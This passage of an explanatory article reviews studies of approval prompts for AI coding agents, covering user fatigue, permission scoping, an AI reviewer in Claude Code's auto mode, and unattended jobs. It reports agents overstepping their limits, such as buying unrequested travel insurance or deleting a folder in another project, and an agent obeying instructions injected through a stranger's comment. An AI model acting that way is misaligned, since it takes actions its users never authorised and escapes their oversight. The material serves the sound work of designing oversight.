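To tell these users apart, researchers need to know how many bad calls and how many good calls each user refuses. This requires someone to judge the calls independently or plant some bad ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

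This is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the prompts, and doesn't report how often these testers refused ordinary commands.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of mistake. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were *overreach*, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions without being asked.

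Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were paying attention. They also treated kinds of overreach differently, with 88.2% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 20.6% approving a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some approvals may reflect real preferences, since a user might welcome the call.

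The two experiments differ too much to compare directly. Yan's participants saw 18 plain-language descriptions in a session of about 11 minutes, while Anthropic's testers reviewed computer commands, sometimes over more than 50 prompts. A developer's working day is probably closer to Anthropic's test.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

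### Fewer prompts and narrower permissions

One remedy is to ask users only about actions with serious consequences. Yan tested two versions. In one, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. In the other, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

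| Who decided | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142.1 seconds |
| A model, with doubtful cases sent to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120.0 seconds |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 128.8 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In the group with standing rules, participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach they saw. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain. The sessions may also have been too short for fatigue to affect the group with 18 prompts.

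Another way to reduce prompts is to let a user permanently approve a narrow kind of call. The usual "Always allow" button approves every call to a tool, whatever its arguments. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and found 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already approved. In one of these calls, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. If the users had chosen "Always allow" for the tools involved, the host would not have asked them about any of the 291 calls.

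Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which lets users choose, for example, to always allow searches within one folder. It caught 278 of the 291 calls, but the researchers defined the boundaries themselves, and crossing one isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer may want the agent to work in a second folder. In a separate test, 16 people chose a permanent permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The higher rate is less worrying because each permission was limited to a particular kind of call.

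### Showing the effect of a call

An approval prompt is easier to judge if it shows what will change. For a wiki edit, software can compare the old and new text and highlight the difference. The description shouldn't come from the agent, because an agent that has followed instructions in a stranger's comment might describe the password notice as "clarify maintenance instructions".

This works less well for a script, whose effects may be hard to predict without running it. Even for simple edits, a clear prompt helps only if Ana reads it. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. If users do read plans more carefully, it would help to ask Ana about the whole task once and then check each call against the plan.

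### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most prompts with a second model that allows or blocks each call. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and the stranger's comment never reaches the reviewer. The reviewer could still detect that the password notice is unrelated to the change of date Ana requested.

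In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. The reviewer did worse on real behaviour in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

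Anthropic also reports tests by the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it appears, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without the reviewer or any other added safeguard.

The reviewer also serves a different purpose from a prompt that enforces Ana's earlier choices. It mainly checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and deleting a local folder often isn't dangerous. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions through auto mode, it caught only six of the 291 calls that went beyond earlier approvals. Michael and Roesner add that users may have little control over such reviewers, or may not know that one is making the decision.

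Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but approval prompts are becoming less common for other work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Approval by a second person

For a rare and irreversible action, such as deleting a production database, a company can require approval from someone other than the agent's user. That person hasn't spent the afternoon approving the agent's commands, so they may notice what the user missed. The approval must come from an account that no agent can use, or two agents could approve each other's work.

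None of these studies tested adding a second approver, so the benefit is an assumption. The drawback is clearer, since each request interrupts another person. If that person receives forty requests a day, they may become as careless as the first approver.

### When nobody is there to ask

The nightly job that checks maintenance notices runs with no one there to answer approval prompts. Its operator can write rules in advance, use an automated reviewer, or queue doubtful calls for a person to review.

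Rules for an agent that runs unattended have to be "allow" or "never", because no one is there to answer an "ask" prompt. Yet Yan's participants chose "ask" 81% of the time. People used to deciding case by case may find it hard to write a policy for an agent they can't watch.

An automated reviewer can decide immediately, but it needs a rule for what happens after repeated refusals. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks a call, the agent can look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code prompts the user in an interactive session. It ends an unattended run, leaving any unfinished work until someone notices.

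A queue leaves the decision to a person but delays the work. If the job proposes the date correction at 03:00 and Ana sees it at 09:00, the notice stays wrong for another six hours. If the job needs five approvals, each depending on the one before, and she checks the queue once a day, the job takes most of a week. By the time she answers, someone else may have edited the page or the job's access token may have expired.

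The operator must also decide what the job does if Ana never answers. It can stop, which leaves the wrong date on the page, or go ahead after a deadline, which makes her approval optional.

Waiting for approval is less of a problem if the job can continue with other work. On Atlassian's server, the job could use `addConfluenceContentSuggestions` to leave the new date as a suggestion, then move on to the next page. Ana could review all the suggestions in the morning. No scope limits the job to suggestions, so the operator would need a separate rule for that.
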